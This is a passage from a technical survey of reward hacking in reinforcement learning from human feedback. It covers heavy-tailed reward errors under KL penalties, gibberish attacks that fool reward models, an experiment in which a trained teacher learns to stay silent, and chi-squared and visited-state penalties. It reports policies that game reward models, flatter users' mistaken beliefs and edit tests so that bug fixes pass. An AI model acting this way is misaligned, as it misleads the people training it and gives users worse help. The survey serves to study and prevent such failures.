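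The true reward barely changes, because at $t = 10^6$ the policy behaves like the base model in 99,999 outputs out of 100,000. If the true reward is light-tailed, the theorem for light tails implies that any gain in its average over the base model shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of unlimited proxy reward and no gain in true reward "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The name slightly overstates the result, which is a model no more useful than before training, though the outcome could be worse if the rare exploits do serious harm.

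This argument doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward, but the reassuring result for light-tailed errors does. If the error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward under the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero.

### Selecting only high-scoring outputs

The problem can also arise with methods that don't use KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also consider sampling from the base model and keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is close to what a quantilizer does. Here too, the outcome depends on the tail of the error.

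Suppose a base model writes an excellent answer, with true reward 10, in 1% of its attempts, and a worthless one, with true reward 0, in the rest. The measured reward is the true reward plus an independent error that exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. To pass a threshold of 20, an excellent answer needs an error above 10, which is eight times as likely as the error above 20 that a worthless answer needs. Excellent answers therefore make up 7.5% of those that pass. At a threshold of 1,000, they need errors above 990 and 1,000 respectively, which are almost equally likely, so the share of excellent answers falls to 1.03%. If errors exceeded $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$ instead, the share would be 99.6% at both thresholds.

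Stricter selection thus helps at first and then loses the gain, because very high scores come mostly from very large errors. By the theorem, the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to the base model's average if error and true reward are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's. If the error's tail is instead lighter than every exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the true reward indefinitely.

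Simulated best-of-N sampling behaved the same way. Kwa and colleagues drew true rewards and errors from known distributions, scaled so that true reward accounted for most of the variation in nearly every case, and increased N from 1 to 65,536. With normal errors, true reward kept rising. With most of the heavy-tailed error distributions, it peaked at an N between about 100 and 1,000 and then declined.

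### When errors depend on quality

Independence is the weakest assumption in the optimistic results. Reward models may err most on particular kinds of answers, and optimization seeks those out.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which dependence alone removes the benefit. True reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right for outputs with true reward below −1 or above 1, and for the mediocre ones in between it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, and all the tails are light. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre outputs, because only their scores contain noise. The true reward of the selected outputs never gets past 1, however strict the selection. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, since among mediocre outputs the better ones still pass more often.)

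Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze two cases in which the error can depend on the true reward. In the first, the two are jointly normal and the true reward varies more than the error. Selecting for the proxy then keeps raising the true reward, even if true reward and error are correlated. The correlation between proxy and true reward fades among the selected outputs, an effect they call benign. In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the true reward is small. With a tail of $t^{-3}$ and an average true reward of 1, outputs scoring above 100 on the proxy have an average true reward of about one millionth. Selection here drives the true reward to its minimum, whereas if the errors were independent, it would return the true reward to the base average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an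 application to value alignment*, had already distinguished useless from harmful over-optimization in this way.

The low-KL result holds without independence, so a commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that presents the heavy-tail argument, went too far in concluding that without independence "we can predict effectively nothing". But the comment is a fair objection to any forecast of whether optimization will help or harm. Kwa and colleagues also use dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, even though the reward models that Kwa's team tested seemed to have light tails.

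### Testing the tails of real reward models

The true reward of an output is unknown, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward model scores instead. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed error but don't prove it. They tested a small OpenAssistant reward model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha.

On 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the small model's scores looked normally distributed. Starling's scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the tests did not establish whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense. Because random tokens poorly represent a base model's output, the researchers also had Starling score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, each at most 133 tokens long. Those scores looked approximately normal.

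Samples of this size can't reveal what happens at probabilities such as $10^{-12}$, where the example's exploits lie. To look further out, Kwa and colleagues ran an adversarial search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence of

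$$0.01 \times (\log 0.01 + 1339.70) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}.$$

The policy's average reward would rise by only 0.02 or 0.03. (The paper reports 0.0257, but its formula gives 0.019. The first figure fits a base reward of −0.33 instead of the stated 0.33.) With the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a policy could gain far more reward by producing only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's outputs. The heavy-tail strategy would gain little here because the exploits were too improbable and their rewards too low.

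A stronger search on newer reward models found much better exploits. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack a reward model. They passed the language model's tokens through a fixed scrambled mapping so that the reward model received nonsense. The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on a public benchmark of reward models. Sequences of random tokens scored −3.4 on average, so random sampling would not have revealed the weakness. Answers written by GPT-5 scored 17.5, and the optimized gibberish scored 43.8. All 800 gibberish responses scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

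Even with a reward of 43.8 for this gibberish, a policy that otherwise answered as well as GPT-5 would gain only 0.26 on average by inserting it 1% of the time. To gain much more, it would have to write gibberish often, which would make the KL divergence large. Zhang, Huo and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their attack shows that the exploits exist but not that a policy could reach them at a low divergence.

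### Bounded rewards and other replies

If no output can score more than $B$ above the base model's average, a policy that uses exploits with frequency $p$ gains at most $pB$ from them, which approaches zero as $p$ does. Bounding the reward therefore prevents catastrophic Goodhart, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. A language model with a limited output length can write only finitely many texts, so its reward is always bounded. The theorem matters in practice only if some of those texts have enormous scores.

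Developers have to bound the reward of each output, not the average. If they apply a bounded function to the average reward and subtract a KL penalty, the average soon reaches a range where further increases barely raise the objective. Training then improves the objective mainly by reducing the KL divergence, and a policy with rare, extreme exploits can keep the average high with the least divergence.

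Clipping also has a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues mention an agent that trades stocks, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its rewards were clipped, the agent would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

Another reply is that low-KL policies are only some of the policies that score highly. The theorem proves that they exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training under a fixed $\beta$, in which case the true reward could improve too. In the example, training would have to discover outputs that the base model produces at most once in $10^{12}$ attempts, and no training run samples that much. Training could more plausibly reach such outputs gradually, by exaggerating a feature that already appears in ordinary outputs, such as a repeated word, and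 that receives more reward as it becomes more extreme.

The outlook is worse for methods that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as the first RLHF work on language models did. The policy must divide this fixed amount of divergence between better answers and exploits. At $t = 10^4$, exploits add about 760 units of reward per nat. If the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, using one nat to improve quality adds 1.4. Under those conditions, nearly all of the divergence goes to exploits, and the true reward stays close to its starting value.

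### Training with artificially heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tried this with a Pythia model of 1 billion parameters. They used a reward model as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared to make the proxy reward. The software adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a fixed target and didn't clip rewards. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later, its completions consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed $10^9$. The run confirms that a KL target can fail when rewards grow very large. The final model exploited its reward openly and often, however, so it isn't the stealthy policy the theorem describes.

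In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the shape of the reward. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores from a small reward model, and used a stronger reward model in place of human judgment. Before training, they raised the size of each score to the power of 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but with a power of 8 a score of 3 becomes 6,561. With the original scores and a KL penalty, the two reward models' scores did not clearly diverge. With the higher powers, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed, while the small model's score generally kept climbing.

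They compared the KL penalty with penalties based on Rényi divergence, which approaches KL divergence as its order approaches 1 and gives more weight to large probability ratios at higher orders. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off. The order-2 divergence is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and the chi-squared divergence is about a million for the power-law policy at $t = 10^4$. However, Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, and the experiment used $\beta = 1$ throughout, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than from the extra weight on large ratios.

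The paper also proves that limiting Rényi divergence bounds the gain in proxy reward when tails fall like $e^{-t^\theta}$, including heavy tails with $\theta$ below 1. The proof doesn't cover power laws such as the $t^{-3}$ example, which have even heavier tails. A bound on proxy reward also doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

In a last experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues adapted the gibberish attack and added a penalty, and the exploitation itself produced the heavy tails. Under the KL penalty, the attacked reward model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score for the same text rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose and levelled off. However, the heavy tails were in the trained policy's scores, while the theorem is about the base model's tails. The experiment therefore shows a KL penalty failing against a real weakness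 in a reward model, but it doesn't establish that the penalty failed for the reason the theorem gives.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on enormous rewards. Developers want the policy to stay close to people they trust, but they measure its distance from a model that imitates those people, so a small measured distance doesn't guarantee that the policy is close to the people themselves.

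Suppose that people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. Training minimizes the KL divergence of people's behaviour from the imitator's predictions, which is an average over what people actually do. This error adds only 0.001 nats to that average, so training does little to correct it. A policy that always takes that action then has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from people's behaviour.

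Cohen and colleagues argue that even a careful imitator has to make such mistakes in new situations. Their theorem uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computable model of the data. It gives each model a starting weight of $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the length in bits of the model's shortest program, then shifts weight towards models that predict the data well. No real computer can run it, but it is a standard for open-minded reasoning with a preference for simple explanations.

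The proof compares two kinds of model. The first predicts that people will go on behaving as they have. The second makes the same predictions until some event $E$ that has never happened before, then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. Its program must also describe the event, the reward and the target score, and include a search for suitable actions. If that takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the second model starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. Because the two models make identical predictions until $E$ happens, no amount of data from before $E$ can change their relative weight.

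When $E$ occurs, the imitator must therefore give the reward-seeking behaviour at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of its predictions. Copying the imitator until then adds no KL divergence, and switching to the reward-seeking behaviour afterwards adds at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats. If $\Delta$ were 100, the total would be at most about 69 nats, however long the policy then acted. This holds however trustworthy the people being imitated are, because the proof doesn't depend on their character.

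More training data helps very little. As more events occur, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened takes more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. For example, reaching the trillionth time step is unprecedented until it happens, and it takes only a few words to describe.

This theorem implies a danger only if several premises hold. The policy must be capable enough to find near-optimal actions, those actions must be bad, and the KL limit must be loose enough to allow the switch to them. Real base models must also resemble Solomonoff induction in giving simple behaviours more probability in new situations than people would. Cohen and colleagues don't claim that current systems fit the theorem, but they think base models may come closer to it as they become better predictors.

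They also find that total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability, is a worse measure than KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base model is perfectly trustworthy. A KL limit at least ensures that anything the base model gives zero probability stays at zero, but an imitator almost never gives anything zero probability.

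### The silent teacher

To test the part of the argument about simple behaviour, Cohen and colleagues had the base model Mixtral-8x7B write conversations between a teacher and a student, and they trained a policy to write the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that rating as reward. Rewards added up over each 256-token episode. Someone might choose this reward in the hope that a kind and helpful teacher makes a student happy.

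A fixed-coefficient penalty was hard to tune. Either the policy found a high-scoring strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget over the whole episode. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it had learned too little.

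With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, which is less than a cheerful reply would earn, but empty exchanges use so few tokens that many more fit into an episode. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in even more. With 10 nats, the policy had moderate success with the same strategy, but the budget was too small to change the spacing or guarantee silence.

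Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, the base model also assigned high probability to more empty replies, so continuing them added almost nothing to the divergence. Similarly, the theorem's policy adds to the divergence when it switches, and adds little afterwards.

By the $-\log p$ minimum from section 2, a policy within 10 nats of the base model can behave in a certain way every time only if the base model does so with probability at least $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." This comparison is rough, because the 10-nat teacher wasn't always silent, but it supports the claim that the base model assigns too much probability to simple patterns.

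Doubling the episode to 512 tokens while keeping the same total budget halved the KL divergence per token. The teacher's share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation took place after the switch. A limit that looks strict per token can thus permit a complete change of behaviour over a long output, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track the total KL divergence.

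GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts in pairs. Each cell gives the share of comparisons that the less optimized teacher won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat policy | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat policy | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A larger KL budget made the teacher's behaviour simpler and worse. The experiment used one task and one base model, and the judge was weak by current standards, though noticing that a teacher isn't speaking takes little skill. The result supports the claim that optimizers can amplify simple behaviour with little KL divergence. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is itself simple to describe, because silence would be simple under any reward. Clipping the rewards would not have helped, because they were all already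 between 0 and 1.

### A base model that asks for help

The proposed remedy keeps the KL limit but uses a pessimistic Bayesian imitator as the base model. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its candidate models of human behaviour, whereas a pessimistic one gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible candidate assigns to it.

| Action | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Average | Pessimistic |
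|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Ask a question | 30% | 40% | 40% | 36.7% | 30% |
| Say nothing | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3.3% | 0% |

In this invented example, the average gives silence a probability of 3.3%, which an optimizer could amplify, while the pessimistic imitator gives it zero. The imitator's probabilities add up to only 80%, and in the remaining 20% of cases it asks a human what to do.

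If one of the plausible candidates correctly describes the trusted people, the pessimistic imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than they do. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the people. A parameter controls how readily the imitator discards candidates. If the correct candidate was on the original list, a cautious enough setting keeps it there throughout with any desired probability below 1. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

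The human help continually takes people's time, and an agent that must wait for it sometimes can't act. Earlier work by Cohen and others proves that the probability of asking falls towards zero over time, since the sum of its cubes over all time steps is finite, but this still allows a great many requests. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator at a realistic scale. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the candidates, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might overlook the same possibility.

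Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. One argued that rewards extend to new situations better than behaviour does. A person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if it involves steps that no person would have taken. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this and claim only that their method could produce somewhat superhuman performance without catastrophe.

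Another approach is to make the reward model pessimistic, which leaves the policy free to behave in new ways. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give pessimistic scores, then trains policies on it and on an ordinary reward model, with and without a KL penalty. The penalty considerably improved results with the ordinary reward model, but policies trained on the pessimistic one did better without it and performed well at a large KL divergence from the base model.

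## Chi-squared penalties and limits on visited states

A KL penalty tolerates rare exploits because the logarithm of even an enormous probability ratio is a modest number. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so that identical distributions have a divergence of zero:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

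The last expression is the variance of the ratio over the base model's own outputs, where its average is always 1.

A policy that always gives the same reply has a chi-squared divergence of 99 from the base policy if the reply's base probability is 1%, and 999,999 if it is one in a million. The KL divergence is only three times as large in the second case.

In the power-law example of section 3, a policy raises the probability of an error above $t$ from $t^{-3}$ to $10/t$. This increase adds about $(10/t)^2 / t^{-3} = 100t$ to the chi-squared divergence. Moving $t$ from $10^4$ to $10^6$ lowers the KL divergence from 0.02 to 0.0003 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from $10^6$ to $10^8$.

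### A cap on the gain in proxy reward

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the average product of two quantities is at most the product of their root-mean-square sizes. Here the two quantities are the ratio's deviation from 1 and the reward's deviation from its base average, $\bar r$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{base}}} - 1\right)(r - \bar r)\right] \le \sqrt{\chi^2}\; \sigma_r.$$

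Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model. With a chi-squared limit of 1, no policy can gain more than one standard deviation. The errors in the power-law example have a variance of 0.75, so the same limit caps the gain from them at 0.87 units. Gaining 15 units requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, but the KL divergence required can be arbitrarily small.

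The bound fails if the variance is infinite. Suppose that errors exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-1.5}$. A policy that raises this probability to $10/t$ at $t = 10^8$ gains 30 units with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.01, and the divergence is even smaller at higher thresholds. A chi-squared limit therefore works for some tails that are too heavy for a KL limit, but it does not work for all tails.

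### The best policy under the penalty

If developers subtract $\beta \chi^2$ from the average reward, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, \max\left(0, \frac{r(y) - k}{2\beta}\right),$$

with the constant $k$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. An output's probability ratio now grows in a straight line with its reward, where under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The table applies both penalties to the example of the user with a mistaken belief from section 2.

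| Reply | Base model | KL, β = 0.2 | KL, β = 0.48 | Chi-squared, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the mistake | 60% | 28.8% | 82.4% | 95.9% |
| Avoids the question | 39% | 0.1% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Endorses the mistake | 1% | 71.1% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.62 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The same $\beta$ doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, so the fairer comparison is between the last two columns, which have the same average proxy reward. At that reward, 10.9% of the KL policy's replies flatter the user, compared with 4.1% of the chi-squared policy's. When $\beta$ is 0.005 or lower, the chi-squared penalty offers no protection, and all of the policy's replies endorse the mistake.

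The penalty also doesn't help when an exploit and an honest solution earn the same reward. Both then get the same probability ratio, so in the bug-fixing example one in 21 passing attempts still comes from editing the tests.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

A cap on proxy gain doesn't show what happens to the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues connect the two by defining a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Outside those states and actions, the two can differ by any amount. A learned reward meets this definition if its errors on the base policy's behaviour are small. When its mean squared error there is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1 - \epsilon$.

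They define reward hacking as when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, the policy that maximizes average speed stops a car on the highway's on-ramp permanently. Highway traffic then flows quickly, but the cars behind the stopped one wait forever, and commutes are far worse than under human-like driving. Under this definition, a chatbot that flatters more than its base model but is better overall isn't reward hacking, even though its flattering replies are exploits.

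Let $c$ be the correlation, and let $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ be the policy's gains over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The main theorem states that

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{c}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof standardizes both rewards and subtracts $c$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1 - c^2$, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality a policy can gain at most $\sqrt{(1 - c^2)\chi^2}$ from it. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

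Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation:

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge c\, G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1 - c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

The table gives the guaranteed true gain for a policy whose proxy gain is one standard deviation.

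| Correlation | Chi-squared divergence | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −1.46 | −1.00 |

At a divergence of 1, no policy can raise the proxy by more than one standard deviation, and if a policy achieves that gain, the tighter bound gives the true gain exactly. If a policy achieves the same proxy gain at a divergence of 4, it has changed more than it needed to. The extra change could have lowered the true reward, and with a correlation of 0.5 the bound no longer guarantees any improvement in true reward.

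The theorem leads to an objective that subtracts the square root of the chi-squared divergence from the proxy reward, with a weight of $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation. This weight is zero for a perfect proxy. Developers can't calculate $c$ without the true reward, so they have to guess or tune the weight. The theorem also requires that the policy never does anything to which the base policy gives zero probability. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. In such cases, maximizing the guarantee prevents hacking but doesn't ensure any improvement.

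### Actions and visited states

An agent's actions change the situation, or state, in which it acts next. Two policies can therefore choose almost the same actions in every state and still end up in very different ones. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state $s$ and takes each action $a$ there:

$$\mu_\pi(s, a) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{state } s \text{ and action } a \text{ at step } t).$$

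The discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ gives less weight to later steps. The theorem limits the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, whereas the usual KL penalty compares action probabilities in whichever states the policy visits.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation in which an agent gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. One policy was only slightly more likely than the base policy to give a little less insulin, so its action probabilities stayed close to the base policy's. But the small reductions added up, and the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. This change is easy to detect by comparing the states the two policies visit.

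They also prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward, whichever common divergence developers choose and however they scale it. In the counterexample, one action leads irreversibly from a good state to a bad one, and the proxy gives the bad state a higher reward. Suppose the base policy takes this action in 1% of steps and the trained policy in 2%. The KL divergence in the good state is only 0.004 nats per step, but after 100 steps the trained policy has a 13% chance of still being there, compared with 37% for the base policy. If both rates are ten times smaller, so is the divergence per step, and the same damage takes ten times as long.

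The result depends on averaging the divergence over steps. Summed over the whole run, the divergence in this example is about 0.2 nats at either pair of rates. Tracking total KL divergence, as Cohen and colleagues advise, therefore addresses part of the problem, but 0.2 nats is still a small total for so large a change.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of limit are the same. The prompt is the only state and the reply is the only action, so training can't change which states occur. For the KL divergence, the limits are still the same if each token counts as an action, because the state is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Agents that use tools or hold long conversations don't meet these conditions, since the same action can have different results and many sequences of actions can lead to the same state.

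### Estimating how often a policy visits each state

Calculating occupancy measures directly is infeasible in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the base policy's. An optimal discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. Their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), alternates between updating the discriminator and training the policy on the proxy reward minus a penalty that grows with the estimated ratio.

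Because the chi-squared penalty uses the ratio itself, a single large discriminator output can destabilize training. ORPO therefore limits the penalty on any one step and discards the most extreme 1% of values at each end when it estimates the overall divergence. These precautions weaken the protection against rare exploits, since an exploit that makes up 0.1% of the policy's steps can drop out of the estimate.

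The discriminator can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that the original implementation updated it too few times and the resulting policies still visited states that the base policy did not. More discriminator training greatly reduced those visits. In two of their environments, they detected no such visits by any policy, but they point out that the discriminator may have missed them.

### Results in five environments

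Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments: traffic control, glucose monitoring, a pandemic simulator, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. The tomato proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. In RLHF, the policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward.

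Each cell shows the median true reward over five random seeds, with each method at its best penalty weight. Higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
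| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than its base policy. Penalties on actions barely changed the true reward in the pandemic and glucose environments, while penalties on visited states improved it. In glucose monitoring, switching the KL penalty from actions alone to both states and actions raised the score from −73.4 to −48.9, and replacing KL with chi-squared then added only 1.3. The type of divergence mattered more in the tomato grid. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on states worked best but still scored far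 below a policy trained on the true reward.

The researchers chose each penalty weight using the true reward, which developers normally can't do. Liu and colleagues instead train the policy to maximize its worst-case reward over all true rewards with an assumed correlation to the proxy, and they select their settings by the same measure. In the same five environments, their policies had competitive true rewards and, as expected from what the method optimizes, better worst-case rewards than ORPO's.

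For RLHF, chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, a gap smaller than the standard deviation over KL seeds (0.27, compared with 0.07 for chi-squared). When GPT-4o mini compared the policies' replies with the base model's, the chi-squared policies won 52.0% to 54.0% of comparisons. The KL policies had a similar median, 51.5%, but one of the five won only 11.9% because it had learned to exploit the reward model.

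Chi-squared also worked over a wider range of weights. Laidlaw and colleagues tried nine weights for each penalty. The median true reward exceeded the base model's for five chi-squared weights, spanning a factor of 100, but for only two KL weights, about a factor of three apart. The wider range may be the more useful advantage, since developers have to choose a weight without seeing the true reward. However, the software added both penalties to the loss, with the K3 estimator for KL, which gave both biased gradients of the kind section 2 describes, so the experiment didn't quite compare the penalties in the theory.

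### When no penalty weight works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, note that keeping a policy near a safe reference forces a trade-off between stopping hacking and allowing real improvement. At worst, no penalty weight does both, and choosing the weight carefully doesn't help.

For example, suppose that the intended behaviour gains 3 units of proxy reward at a divergence of 2, and the exploit gains 10 units at a divergence of 3. The intended behaviour ranks above the base policy only if the penalty weight is below 1.5, and above the exploit only if the weight exceeds 7. As a developer gradually lowers the weight, the best policy therefore switches straight from the base policy to the exploit, at a weight of about 3.3.

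In the alternative that Opryshko and colleagues propose, the agent checks each surprising new experience before learning from it. It simulates some further training with and without the experience, scores both resulting policies using its current estimates of reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. The method doesn't limit distance from a base policy. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the final agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs some initial experience without hacking. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this experience in versions with the exploit removed.

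### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the chi-squared divergence to a different source of error, which is a shortage of human comparisons. Suppose that people compare pairs of replies sampled from the base model. Those comparisons say a lot about policies that write similar replies and little about policies that write rare ones. The coverage coefficient measures this:

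$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

A low value means good coverage. In the example with the mistaken user, the value is 1.7 for a policy that always corrects the mistake and 100 for one that always endorses it.

The average error of a learned reward under a new policy grows no faster than the square root of that policy's coverage coefficient. Subtracting a chi-squared penalty therefore implements pessimism, which means rating a policy lower when the data allow a larger error in its estimated reward.

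Chi-squared preference optimization modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so the reward of a reply with probability ratio $z$ is $\beta \log z$ plus an unknown constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. Training adjusts the policy to make these implied rewards better predict people's choices. The chi-squared version replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$ and clips large differences between implied rewards.

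The $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues keep the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can give some replies zero probability, as it did to the evasive replies above, and their implied reward is then undefined. Any positive weight on the KL term prevents this.

If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the combined penalty limits the best policy's probability ratio to roughly $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ with the KL penalty alone. For $R = 2$ and $\beta = 0.2$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

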